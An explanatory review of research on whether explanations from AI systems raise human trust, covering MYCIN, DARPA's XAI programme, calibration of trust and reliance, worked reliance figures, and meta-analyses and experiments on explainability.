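# Explainable AI and trust: do explanations make people trust AI systems more, and does querying them in quiet periods help?

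## What do explanation and trust mean when the system is a machine?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to build systems that can give people reasons for what they do. It matters to anyone who must act on a machine's output without checking all of it, such as a doctor reading a suggested diagnosis or an operator supervising a drone. Designers, armed forces and regulators often assume that these people will trust a system more if it can explain its reasoning. A related proposal is that operators should question the system in quiet periods to learn how it behaves before they depend on it, because they have no time for questions in an emergency.

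Trust can rise whether or not a system deserves it. Relying more on a system helps people when it is right and harms them when it is wrong. Anyone testing these proposals therefore needs separate terms for what the system provides, what the person feels, what the person does, and how good the system is.

### What counts as an explanation

An explanation is information a system gives about why it produced an output or took an action. Two related terms are broader. Transparency is the availability of information about a system's aims, reasoning, state and expected behaviour. Intelligibility is how well a user can understand and predict what the system does.

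A system can be very transparent but barely intelligible. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence*, a 2025 US Air Force Research Laboratory paper by Alarcon and Capiola, gives deep neural networks as the example. They pass data through so many weighted connections that no person could take in all the information, even if every number were shown. Intelligibility also depends on the person. An engineer and a pilot may read the same display and form different mental models, which are the working pictures of the system they use to predict its behavior.

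A system's explanation facility is the part that answers users' questions about its reasoning. A famous early one belonged to MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers wrote in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, first published in 1977 by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which MYCIN explains a single step of its reasoning about one patient. The program prompts the doctor to enter whether the patient caught an infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN then displays a message that the answer will help determine the category of organism. The message lists three laboratory findings already established and adds that, if the infection did not come from the hospital, there is strong evidence for one family of bacteria.

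Doctors could also ask MYCIN how it decides that an organism might be streptococcus. The program answered from its stored rules, without referring to a particular patient, so its answer described its general behaviour. Researchers now call an explanation of one output "local" and an explanation of the whole system "global". A local explanation is relevant to deciding whether to accept that output, and a global one to predicting how the system will behave later. Questions asked in a quiet period will often have to be global, because there may be no live case to ask about.

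An explanation of either kind may be false. MYCIN's explanations were faithful, meaning they reported what actually produced the output, because it printed the rules it had used. Other systems don't guarantee this, and whether a language model's written account of its own reasoning is faithful is a hard question.

### From MYCIN to DARPA

MYCIN's explanation facility began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history from inside the project, recounts how Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the rule the program was working on, in programming code. His colleagues saw that showing the rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to a doctor. Over the next two years Randall Davis turned the command into WHY, which a user could repeat to move up the chain of reasoning, and added HOW to move back down. The team hoped explanations would help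 people accept the program as well as understand it, since people who found its reasoning sensible on several test cases might be readier to trust it on new ones. In *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes* (1981), Teach and Shortliffe had 146 physicians rate 15 possible demands on a computer consultant from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its decisions scored highest, at 1.42, while never making an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45. However, more than half of the physicians had signed up for a course on medical computing, and the survey recorded what they said they wanted, which is weaker evidence than whether they went on to trust such a system. In the 1980s most commercial expert systems, programs that reason from rules supplied by human specialists, copied MYCIN's approach and inherited its limits. MYCIN could display a rule but contained no information about why the rule's conclusion followed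 from its conditions, and it sometimes misinterpreted what a user was asking.

Machine learning then made this method unworkable. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals from the US Defense Department's advanced research agency, attributed the problem partly to AI's own success. Older programs reasoned with symbols people could more or less read, so they could print a trace of their steps. Newer ones learned their own internal representations from data and performed better, but left no readable trace. DARPA wanted techniques that would let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" such systems. The programme ran from 2017 to 2021, with eleven teams building explainable systems and a twelfth studying the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), list questions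 that a system should be able to answer for its users, including "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" They also propose to judge explanations by users' satisfaction, the accuracy of their mental model, their performance on the task, and whether their trust is appropriate. A news report on the original call, Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Artificial Intelligence To Explain Itself* (2016), described one of the research goals a little differently, as finding out whether trust grows when a system explains itself. Greater trust isn't always appropriate, since an explanation that exposes a weak spot ought to lower a user's trust there.

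### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The idea of appropriate trust predates DARPA's programme and comes from research on autopilots, ships' navigation and factory controls. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent may be a person or a machine. Uncertainty and vulnerability matter because someone who can check every answer without effort, or who loses nothing by a wrong one, has little need for trust.

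Reliance means accepting the system's advice, following it, or handing over the task. Trustworthiness is how far the system deserves to be relied on for a given task. Lee and See separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance because other factors also affect whether people rely on a system. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not have time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill matter too. A worker may also distrust a system but use it because there is no practical alternative.

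There is a similar gap between the system and the user's attitude toward it. Alarcon and Capiola separate the objective information a machine presents from the user's perception of it, and in their model trust depends on the perception. A fluent explanation could in principle improve that perception without improving the machine.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call too much trust "overtrust" and too little "distrust", and give real cases of how each can lead people to rely on automation inappropriately. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

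Besides the overall level of trust, Lee and See consider resolution, which is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment or just to the system as a whole. If a translation program is excellent in French and poor in Finnish, a user who trusts it moderately in both languages may have the average about right but trust it too little in French and too much in Finnish.

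### Measuring an attitude and an action

Trust is an attitude, so researchers mostly measure it with questionnaires, asking participants to rate how reliable a system seems or how willing they would be to depend on it. Experimenters can measure reliance through behaviour. They can record how often a person's final answer matches the system's, or ask for an answer before showing the advice and record how often the person switches. When the answer is a number, such as a price, they can measure how far the person moves from the first estimate towards the advice. They can also measure time spent checking, but this is harder to interpret, because a long pause may mean suspicion or only that the explanation took a while to read.

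Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. For example, a participant can rate a system highly because it tends to agree with them, but that rating does not show whether they would notice its mistakes.

The behavioural measures also have limits. Eight of the 22 experiments reported agreement, which does not distinguish people the advice persuaded from people who had already reached the same answer. Switching, also reported in eight, avoids this problem but counts a change to a wrong answer the same as a change to a right one. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, which measures the overall result but does not show whether people caught the system's errors or just went along with a good system. Whatever the average effect of explanations on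 trust ratings, a higher rating does not establish that people accept more advice or, if they do, that they decide better.

The experimental settings also limit how widely the findings apply. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, mostly paid online workers, and that seven simulated the AI. Most involved one-off interactions, which are a poor match for an operator who works with the same system for months.

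### A hundred decisions

Over-reliance means accepting the system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. The simplest way to express them as rates is to measure over-reliance as the share of the system's wrong answers that a person accepts, and under-reliance as the share of its right answers that the person rejects.

Suppose an AI chooses between two options 100 times and is right 80 times. A user sees each answer and accepts or rejects it. Because there are only two options, rejecting a wrong answer always gives the right one. The invented figures below compare the same user without and with explanations.

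| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 80 | 60 | 64 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 8 | 16 |
| All answers accepted | 68 | 80 |
| Under-reliance | 20 of 80 (25%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Over-reliance | 8 of 20 (40%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Correct final decisions | 60 + 12 = 72 | 64 + 4 = 68 |

With the explanations, acceptance rises from 68 to 80, but correct decisions fall from 72 to 68, because people accept four more right answers and eight more wrong ones. An experimenter who recorded only acceptance would report that the explanations had worked.

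The result in the right-hand column is worse, because the user accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, 80%. That rate matches the system's accuracy, so the user's trust looks perfectly calibrated, but accepting answers at random would work as well. Without explanations, the same person accepted 75% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, and so had some ability to tell them apart. In Lee and See's terms, the overall level of trust now fits the system, but trust no longer has resolution, meaning it doesn't vary with whether the system is right.

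Accepting every answer would have scored 80, better than either column. That is an uncomfortable result for anyone who has a human check a fairly good system, but it depends on counting all errors equally. If accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one, as it may in medicine or in choosing targets, the user who accepted only eight wrong answers could easily be the best of the three.

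The choice of denominator matters as much as the choice of measure. Suppose the user with explanations had answered each question before seeing the AI's answer. Where the AI was wrong, the user started with the same wrong answer in ten cases and the right answer in the other ten, but gave up six of those right answers for the AI's. Where the AI was right, the user started with a wrong answer in 30 cases and corrected 14 of them. As in the table, the user accepted 16 wrong answers and 64 right ones in total.

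Raees and Papangelis list a definition of over-reliance that counts only the cases where the advice led the user to change a right first answer to a wrong one, and divides that count by all cases of initial disagreement. There are 40 such disagreements here, so over-reliance is 6 of 40, or 15%. The matching figure for under-reliance is 16 of 40, or 40%. Under-reliance is therefore this user's main fault by this definition, whereas the simple rates for the same decisions give 80% for over-reliance and 20% for under-reliance.

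Some researchers avoid the shared denominator by measuring separately how often people who start out wrong accept right advice (14 of 30 here) and how often people who start out right reject wrong advice (4 of 10). Ten of the 22 experiments in the review used this approach, ten used the traditional one, which considers only the advice and the final decision, and two measured whether the technology's influence on the person did good or harm. The first two approaches differ over whether to count the ten cases in which the user and the AI began with the same wrong answer. The advice did not cause those errors, which is a reason to leave them out of a study of how advice affects judgement. But a hospital that employs the user to catch the AI's mistakes would want them counted, since all sixteen wrong answers reach the patient.

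## Why might a system that explains itself be trusted more?

Researchers often write as if explanations produce trust without saying how. *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (Kästner, Langer and colleagues, 2021) quotes twelve publications that link the two directly and five more cautious ones that refer to "appropriate" trust. It calls their shared assumption the explainability-trust hypothesis. At least three mechanisms could explain the link. An explanation might help people understand a system well enough to predict it, let them check the answer in front of them, or just make a good impression. How much the same person trusts the same system can depend on which mechanism is at work.

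### Understanding the system

Explanations may increase trust by improving the user's mental model of the system, so that its behaviour is less surprising. Studies of industrial automation suggest that predictability affects trust. In research that Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large fault of constant size, and people continued to rely on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. Similarly, someone who knows that a kitchen scale reads 50 grams too high can still bake with it by subtracting 50 grams from each reading.

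Lee and See describe three kinds of information a user might have about a system. Performance is what the system does and how reliably it has done it. Process is how the system works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether they intended it for the present use.

Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model in 2014. It focuses more on what an operator needs to know about what a system is currently doing. It adapts an older account of situation awareness, in which a person notices what is happening, understands what it means and anticipates what will happen next. Level 1 covers the system's current state, goals and plan. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account. Level 3 covers the outcome it predicts and how uncertain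 that prediction is.

Suppose a drone carrying blood from a hospital to a rural clinic leaves the direct route halfway through its flight. The operator could have any of the following information.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Performance | The drone completed 194 of its last 200 flights, and five of the six failures happened in strong wind |
| Process | Its planner uses the wind forecast to estimate the charge each route needs, then picks the route that leaves most in reserve |
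| Purpose | Its designers meant it to carry loads of up to two kilograms between surveyed landing sites |
| SAT Level 1 | It is flying to the northern clinic, has 61% of its charge left and is turning east into the valley |
| SAT Level 2 | A headwind over the ridge would use more charge than the longer valley route |
| SAT Level 3 | It should land in 14 minutes with 22% charge, with a one in ten chance of having to turn back |

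The operator can learn the first three items before take-off, so they suit displaced transparency, Christopher Miller's term for giving information before or after a system acts. The SAT items describe a particular flight, and two of them change from minute to minute.

One kind of information can also substitute for another. An operator who knows that the planner depends on the forecast can work out that the drone will do badly when the forecast is wrong, even without having seen it happen. Lee and See expect trust to be steadier when it rests on several kinds of information rather than one, and to suffer when they conflict. They also point out that the most reliable automation may need algorithms too complex for its operators to follow, and that in some circumstances a simpler, less capable system might do better overall because people would know when to use it.

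If explanations raise trust by improving understanding, people should get better at predicting the system, and the benefit should last into later cases that come without an explanation. Trust should also fall when people learn something discouraging about the system. People who cannot follow the explanation should gain little, and there is some support for this last prediction. In *Social Explainability of AI*, Kroeger, Slocombe and colleagues (2022) found that more technical information was associated with higher trust among people with high digital literacy. Trust was lowest among people with low digital literacy who received purely technical explanations.

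### Checking the answer

On the checking route, the user learns something about one output but may not get better at predicting the next. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, imagine an experienced dermatologist whose diagnosis of a skin lesion conflicts with an AI's. The doctor hesitates to overrule the AI because, on average, it is more accurate than doctors of similar experience. An explanation tool then shows that the parts of the image that contributed most to the AI's answer are far from the lesion. The doctor sees no plausible medical connection and decides to ignore the AI in this case.

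The doctor could see that something was wrong mainly because they knew about skin. A patient looking at the same highlighted image might not have noticed. The explanation must also look different when the AI is wrong, and sometimes it doesn't. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) retells an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in which a tool produced two heatmaps of a photograph of a dog. One showed the evidence that the animal was a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it was a transverse flute, but they looked so similar that nobody could have used them to catch a mistake.

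Checking should raise trust in right answers and lower it in wrong ones, so average trust may not change. Without explanations, the invented user from earlier accepted 60 of an AI's 80 right answers and 8 of its 20 wrong ones. If explanations helped this user accept 64 right answers and only 4 wrong ones, total acceptance would stay at 68, so counting acceptances alone would miss the rise in correct decisions from 72 to 80.

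### Making an impression

The third possibility is that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and pay little attention to its content. Lee and See's account of how trust forms readily allows for this. They describe an analytic process, in which people reason from evidence; an analogical one, in which they place a system in a familiar category and trust it as they trust others of that kind; and an affective one, based on feeling. In their model, feeling influences analysis more than analysis influences feeling. People are used to hearing reasons from experts, so they may associate a program that gives reasons with expertise and trust it more.

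Their review also collects cases in which presentation changed trust with no obvious link to quality. A research article seemed more trustworthy with a formal photograph of its author and less trustworthy with an informal one. Pilots were more likely to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. None of these studies tested an explanation of an AI's reasoning, so they make it plausible, but do not show, that explanations affect trust through the impression they give.

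Judging a system by the impression its explanations make is sometimes reasonable. If only well-made systems could produce sensible explanations, a sensible explanation would be decent evidence of a well-made system. That evidence gets weaker as fluent explanations become easier to produce. If explanations increase trust only by making a good impression, trust should rise by a similar amount for right and wrong answers, and an explanation with no useful content should increase trust nearly as much as a real one.

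### Perhaps people just watch what the system does

A rival explanation is that people trust machines that work. The best-known evidence comes from Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996), in which people ran a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Jieun Lee later rebuilt the plant for a doctoral thesis, *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), which describes the task in detail. Milk flows from a vat through a heater. Milk that is too cool goes round again, and milk that is too hot burns and goes to waste. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible, either setting the pump's flow rate by hand or leaving it to an automatic controller. In some of Lee's sessions the pump delivered 10% more than requested or varied at random, and the displayed flow rate could be wrong in similar ways.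 After each run the operators rated, among other things, how well the pump did its job, how predictable it was and how much they trusted it.

Muir and Moray found that trust ratings depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even when it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component but not to independent components. With a few exceptions, trust changed very little with experience. Operators tended to use the automation they trusted, and the more they trusted it, the less they monitored it.

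This evidence suggests that an explanation would be unlikely to restore trust in a pump that operators can see malfunctioning. It might still raise trust by making the pump seem more competent, which would be the impression route again. However, the experiments varied the plant's faults and did not compare a pump that explained itself with one that didn't. They show what operators based their trust on when they had mostly the pump's behaviour to judge by.

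Lee's results complicate the finding about competence. Lee analysed nine of the twelve students who took part, excluding three who let the plant crash. A rating called "responsibility" accounted for 76% of the variation in overall trust, against 62% for competence. But the responsibility questions asked whether the pump did the task it was designed for and kept the system's volume steady, which is close to asking whether it worked. The two studies therefore largely agree that performance matters, and differ more in how they label it. Trust also rose slightly with experience in some conditions. With an accurate pump, it went from about 78 to 82 out of 100 over four runs.

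In Lee's experiment, faults in the pump itself had no clear overall effect on trust, but trust averaged 83 when the display was accurate and 75 when it was wrong at random. Nine operators are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that people may care about the quality of the information they receive as well as the machine's behaviour.

Observed competence is also a limited basis for trust because someone has to observe it. Lee and See note that an operator can't watch an automatic controller at work without handing over to it. An operator who distrusts the controller will leave it switched off and so see nothing to change that opinion. An explanation could give such a person a reason to try it. Lee and See report that Muir and Moray's operators started with high trust in the automation's purpose after reading a description of it, before they had seen much of its performance.

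People can also trust a machine without watching or understanding it. Kroeger and colleagues give the example of passengers who board a plane knowing little about how it flies and nothing about the pilot, because they trust the system that regulates both.

### Whether trust needs explanation at all

The claim that explainability is necessary for trust is still common, according to *Trust, Explainability and AI* (2025), a University of Sydney talk abstract. The passengers are a counterexample to the literal claim, because they trust without an explanation. But explanation can be one of the things that justify trust, as Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues say in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They call trust "warranted" when the system's trustworthiness causes it, and allow two sources for it: the system's reasoning and its behaviour. On this view, a user's warranted trust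 could rest on a sound explanation, a long record of success, or both.

Rudin and her colleagues favour interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to read directly, over opaque models with explanations added afterwards. They reject the idea that an explanation's job is to create trust. In their view, an interpretable model lets users decide whether to trust it, and they may well decide not to. For example, a bank might score loan applications with a short list of points. A manager who sees that the list deducts points for living in a certain district may refuse to use it, but would have trusted it more if the bank had kept it hidden. If success were measured by trust, hiding the list would count as the better design.

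Kästner and colleagues reach a similar position by asking why explanations so often fail to raise trust. Sometimes trust is already as high as it can go, sometimes the explanation reveals a problem, and sometimes the user can't understand it or can't use it to evaluate the system. They recommend that engineers aim for trustworthiness, which they define as requiring that the system work properly in its context and that the person concerned be in a position to believe so with good reason. Explanations help with the second requirement. By this definition, a new cancer detector can be trustworthy to the engineer who understands it but not to an oncologist who has no insight into it. This is an odd use of the word, since most people would say that the detector deserves the same reliance from both but only the engineer can tell. The advice is still sound if the word is used in its ordinary sense,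 because designers have much more control over how a system works and what evidence comes with it than over anyone's attitude.

Ferrario and Loi go further and argue that explanations can do little to increase a user's trust, even in principle. They take trust to mean relying on someone without keeping watch. In its full form, which they call paradigmatic trust, a person monitors a system little or not at all because they believe it is trustworthy. To increase this kind of trust, an explanation would have to show that the system is reliable and so justify less monitoring. But explanations don't measure reliability. That takes testing on many cases, which works just as well on an opaque system. Explanations are useful for examining suspicious outputs, as the dermatologist did. Since this is monitoring, a doctor who uses explanations properly is, in this sense, trusting the AI less.

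For the patient, by contrast, if explanations help the doctor catch the AI's errors, the doctor and the AI together become more reliable, and the patient has better reason to trust the pair. Ferrario and Loi accept the paradoxical consequence that the public can trust AI only if it can trust the people who use AI not to trust it completely.

This dispute is partly about words. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, so a driver can trust the brakes and still have them tested every year. But the link between trust and reduced monitoring isn't just a matter of definition, since Muir and Moray found it in their operators. The claim that explanations can't justify less monitoring is weaker. The drone operator who knows that the planner depends on the wind forecast can watch closely on days of changeable weather and do other work on calm ones. Ferrario and Loi could reply that flight records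 sorted by weather would justify the same policy without an explanation. They would be right where such records exist, and they are also right that a model with an explanation and little testing doesn't deserve more trust than an opaque one that has succeeded in many more, and more varied, cases. But in conditions too rare or too new to have left a record, knowing how the system works may be the best guide.

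### Wood on military systems

New and rare conditions are normal in war. Both the US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross list explainability as a factor in the responsible use of military AI, but Wood, a philosopher, thinks they overrate it. Explanations are valuable to the engineers who design a system and the people who investigate its failures, but he argues that people who use it in the field mostly need to predict what it will do.

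Many autonomous weapons contain no AI to explain. An anti-radiation missile homes in on the kind of radio signals that radar stations emit, and a soldier can use it responsibly by knowing when it does and doesn't work. For more complex systems, Wood asks who would read the explanation, since nobody can read one during a mission if the weapon operates without human supervision. An explanation given beforehand would either list too many possible situations to be useful or leave out some that matter, because no one knows exactly what the system will encounter.

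A human supervising the system in combat has little time to read explanations. A short explanation may omit the factor that is about to cause an error, and a full one may take an engineer to understand. Wood also worries that commanders might come to believe that anyone who can read the explanations can operate the system, or that training on one system is enough to operate a similar one. Explainability could then become what he calls a "check box", which permits deployment without anyone who knows the system well.

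Wood would prefer operators to work like the handlers of military dogs. A dog's mind is opaque, but a handler who has trained with a particular dog can tell when it is about to misbehave. An animal psychologist might explain dogs' behavior better than the handler and still be worse at predicting what this dog will do. Wood says that he can tell apart six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, but that describing them to a stranger would not help much. A stranger told that Buddy sniffs faster when he knows there is food nearby would not know how fast Buddy normally sniffs.

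Wood's other main example is the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. He blames overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface and bad coordination between units, and doubts that explanations of the system's processes would have prevented the shootdown. The example counts more against explaining a system's reasoning than against transparency in general, because a better interface is also a way to show operators what a system has detected. That kind of transparency belongs to the first level of the SAT model.

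The article is a philosophical argument and reports no experiment in which trained handlers outperformed people who had explanations. Much of it is compatible with the understanding route. Wood agrees that operators need a good mental model, but he disputes the assumption that explanations are the way to get one. Buddy's owner learned by watching the dog over many walks. Whether an operator could learn as much by asking questions is a separate issue, though the stranger's difficulty suggests that answers are more informative to someone who already has some experience of normal behaviour.

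### Telling the routes apart

Explanations could raise average trust through understanding, checking or impression, so an experiment has to change something besides the explanations to tell these routes apart. The table shows the results to expect if each route acted alone. "Benefit" means any initial improvement the explanations produced in trust or in how well trust matched correctness.

| Experiment | Understanding | Checking | Impression |
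|---|---|---|---|
| Compare right and wrong answers | Trust falls for the kinds of error users have learned to expect | Trust rises for right answers and falls for wrong ones | Trust rises for both |
| Substitute explanations with no useful content | Benefit disappears | Benefit disappears | Trust stays high |
| Remove the explanations after practice | Benefit lasts | Benefit disappears | No clear prediction |
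| Ask users to predict the system's behaviour in new cases | Predictions improve | Little change | No change |
| Make the system less reliable but keep the explanations equally polished | Trust falls if the explanations reveal the new weakness | Trust falls for the additional wrong answers | Trust stays high |

The experiment in the last row is close to one that Ferrario and Loi draw from Jacovi and colleagues' definition. If warranted trust is trust caused by trustworthiness, a researcher can change how trustworthy a system is and see whether trust changes too. However, participants who learn which answers were wrong will probably trust a worse system less, whatever its explanations look like. Muir and Moray's operators reacted to any visible sign of incompetence. To address this, an experimenter could withhold outcome feedback, or add a group that sees the same answers without explanations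 and check whether trust falls further in the group that gets explanations.

Real users may do several of these things. A doctor might check the explanations in the first few cases, find them sensible, and then feel reassured just by the presence of an explanation. A single questionnaire at the end of the session wouldn't reveal this change, but a case-by-case record of which answers the doctor accepted could show when the checking stopped.

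## Do people trust AI systems more when they explain themselves?

On average, people trust AI systems slightly more when the systems explain themselves, if trust is measured by questionnaire. The broadest evidence comes from Atf and Lewis (2025), *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, a meta-analysis, which is a study that combines the results of earlier ones. It selected 90 of 1,305 papers and found a correlation of 0.196 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it.

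### A correlation of 0.196

Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two things don't tend to rise or fall together. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that goes along with variation in the other. The square of 0.196 is about 0.04, so explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. The rest comes from other factors, including how well the system works, people's existing views of technology, and noise in the questionnaires.

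The effect is modest, but larger than a four per cent share of the variation suggests. If the same correlation came from an experiment in which half the participants saw explanations, average trust would be 0.4 standard deviations higher in that half. A person picked at random from that half would report more trust than a person picked at random from the other half about 61% of the time, against 50% if explanations did nothing. A company with a million users would notice the difference, but couldn't use it to predict reliably how any one of them would react.

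The 95% confidence interval for the average effect runs from 0.174 to 0.218. It is narrow because it draws on 90 studies, and it describes only the uncertainty about the average. Atf and Lewis used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs between studies, and they report an I-squared of about 78%. This means that about 78% of the variation in the studies' results reflects real differences between them, and the rest is chance variation from sampling different people. Explanations probably don't have a single effect on trust, so a designer needs to know what kind of explanation and user each result came from.

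The average is also less certain than its interval suggests, mainly because Atf and Lewis pool surveys with experiments and don't report them separately. In an experiment, the researcher decides who sees an explanation, so the explanation probably caused any difference in trust. In a survey, the same person typically rates both how well a system explains itself and how much they trust it, so someone who already likes the system may rate it highly on both.

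The inclusion rules are unclear too. Atf and Lewis say they excluded qualitative studies but list 30 that used qualitative measures, and it is hard to see how an interview would yield a correlation. They call the effect moderate in some places, including the abstract, and weak in others. By a common rule of thumb, a correlation of 0.1 is small and one of 0.3 is medium, so either word is defensible, but people who read only the abstract will see the stronger one. They also largely leave out generative AI, now the kind most people use.

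### Separating surveys from experiments

A second meta-analysis does separate surveys from experiments. Yu (2025) combined 120 studies of trust in AI in a doctoral thesis, *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, and found a correlation of 0.26 between transparency and trust (interval 0.21 to 0.31). The correlation was 0.47 in surveys and 0.25 in experiments. There were few surveys, and their interval, 0.12 to 0.81, includes the experimental figure, so the gap could be due to chance. But a higher correlation in surveys is what one would expect if satisfied users rate a system highly on everything.

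The experimental figure is the one to use, and its interval, from 0.20 to 0.30, is well above zero. Giving people information about how a system works does seem to increase trust somewhat. Yu's figures are probably closer to Atf and Lewis's than they look, because Yu adjusted for the unreliability of questionnaires, and that adjustment raises correlations. Yu's "transparency" is also broader than explanation, since it covers any disclosure of a system's rules and logic. The thesis's literature search ended in April 2023, before much research on generative AI had appeared, a weakness it shares with the other meta-analysis.

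Yu also estimates how much the true correlation varies across settings, which I-squared does not show. The correlation should fall between 0.01 and 0.51 in about 80% of settings. So in about one setting in ten, transparency would have no effect on trust or would reduce it, and in another one in ten it would have a large effect.

In Yu's thesis, trust had a correlation of 0.70 with how able people *thought* the AI was, but only 0.24 with its performance, about the same as with transparency. In experiments, the correlation with performance was just 0.15. This weak link seems to contradict Muir and Moray, whose operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Those operators watched a pump run for hours, whereas most experiments on explanations are one-off sessions that give people little chance to find out how good the system is. Participants may have to judge its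 ability from whatever else is on the screen, including the explanation.

### Pilots who checked less

In the mid-2010s, NASA was developing a planner for a future job in which one person on the ground would help manage several airliners. If an aircraft couldn't land at its destination, the planner would recommend another airport. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues had 12 airline pilots use it in a realistic simulation. Each pilot worked through six scenarios under time pressure, with six aircraft to land in each.

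The planner had three versions. The basic one named an airport and runway and gave simple facts such as the runway's length. The second added a prediction (Level 3 in the SAT model) of the chance of landing on the first attempt, for example 55%. The third also gave reasoning (Level 2), in short statements about the route, the approach and the landing. With all three, pilots could look up the weather reports and airport charts themselves.

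The pilots rated their trust after using each version. Trust was lowest for the basic version and highest for the one that gave reasons, and the overall difference was statistically significant (F(2, 22) = 4.39, p < 0.05). The pilots also looked up the weather or charts behind a recommendation less often with the other two versions (28–44% of the time) than with the basic one (62–65%).

The reasons seem to have had little to do with the drop in checking, because pilots checked about as often when they saw only the probability as when they saw the reasons too. The overall test of trust does not show whether adding the reasons made a difference. The experiment is therefore better evidence that pilots respond to a stated risk than that they respond to an explanation of the planner's reasoning.

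Sadler and colleagues write in their abstract that pilots also agreed with the planner more as it became more transparent, but their own test found no significant effect of transparency on agreement. Pilots accepted between 73% and 95% of recommendations whichever version they used, which left little room for an increase. The experiment also can't show whether pilots were wrong to check less. The planner always recommended the option that its own calculations rated safest, so pilots never faced a recommendation that was bad by those calculations.

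### Experiments since 2025

Most newer experiments also report increases in trust, but the sizes vary widely. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people the kinds of chart that data scientists use to explain a model's output, such as a ranking of the factors that influenced it. Each person rated the same charts with and without a written explanation by a large language model. The text raised trust by 0.26 points on a five-point scale, and the increase appeared in all seven decision scenarios. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. However, both conditions included a chart, so the experiment did not compare having an explanation with having none.

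The text also raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points, and a statistical analysis linked almost all of the gain in trust to this increase. This would support the idea that explanations build trust by improving users' mental models if the ratings reflected actual understanding, but Truss and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether they did. A fluent paragraph might make readers feel well informed without enabling them to predict anything, and an explanation that worked only by making a good impression could produce the same result.

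Explanations may increase trust more when they point at something specific. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) describes an experiment with a system that recommended accepting or rejecting changes to a program. One version gave only its recommendation, a second added general reasons, and a third also attached explanations to the relevant lines of code. Participants (34, judging by the degrees of freedom) trusted the third version significantly more than the first (F(2, 66) = 8.25, partial eta squared 0.2). When each person tries every version, partial eta squared leaves out the stable differences between trusting and distrustful people, so 0.2 means that the version accounted for a fifth of the remaining variation. This can't be compared with Atf and Lewis's 4%, because those differences make up much of the variation in an ordinary correlation.

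The largest effect comes from a simulated loan-approval task. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) reports average trust of 2.98 out of five with no explanation, 3.51 with a basic one, 3.87 with one that referred to the context and 4.22 with an interactive one. The gap between no explanation and an interactive one is about 1.8 standard deviations, more than four times what the average correlation implies. Because this result is preliminary and so far from the rest of the literature, it needs repeating before designers rely on it. Related research on performance also gives reason for caution. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), a meta-analysis, found that explanations improve people's work only slightly beyond what the AI's advice does alone, and that studies with a higher risk of bias report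 larger gains.

### A robot and a game of Snake

Any effect of explanations on trust may also wear off. In *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) asked 60 people to play the computer game Snake while a small robot crossed a map on the table beside them. They had to press a button whenever the robot entered a certain kind of square, such as a comet on a map of space. Half also heard a one-sentence explanation that the robot was programmed to avoid those squares. Everyone did this three times, each with a different map, and each crossing took about a minute.

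Rosenthal and Carter measured trust through behaviour by having people play Snake while monitoring a robot. Snake can't be paused, so players lose points by looking at the robot, and those who trust it should watch it less and play better. On the first two maps, people given the explanation pressed more keys and lost fewer games than those without it. By the third map the two groups played equally well, presumably because everyone had now seen what the robot did. Both groups quickly reported the robot's errors throughout.

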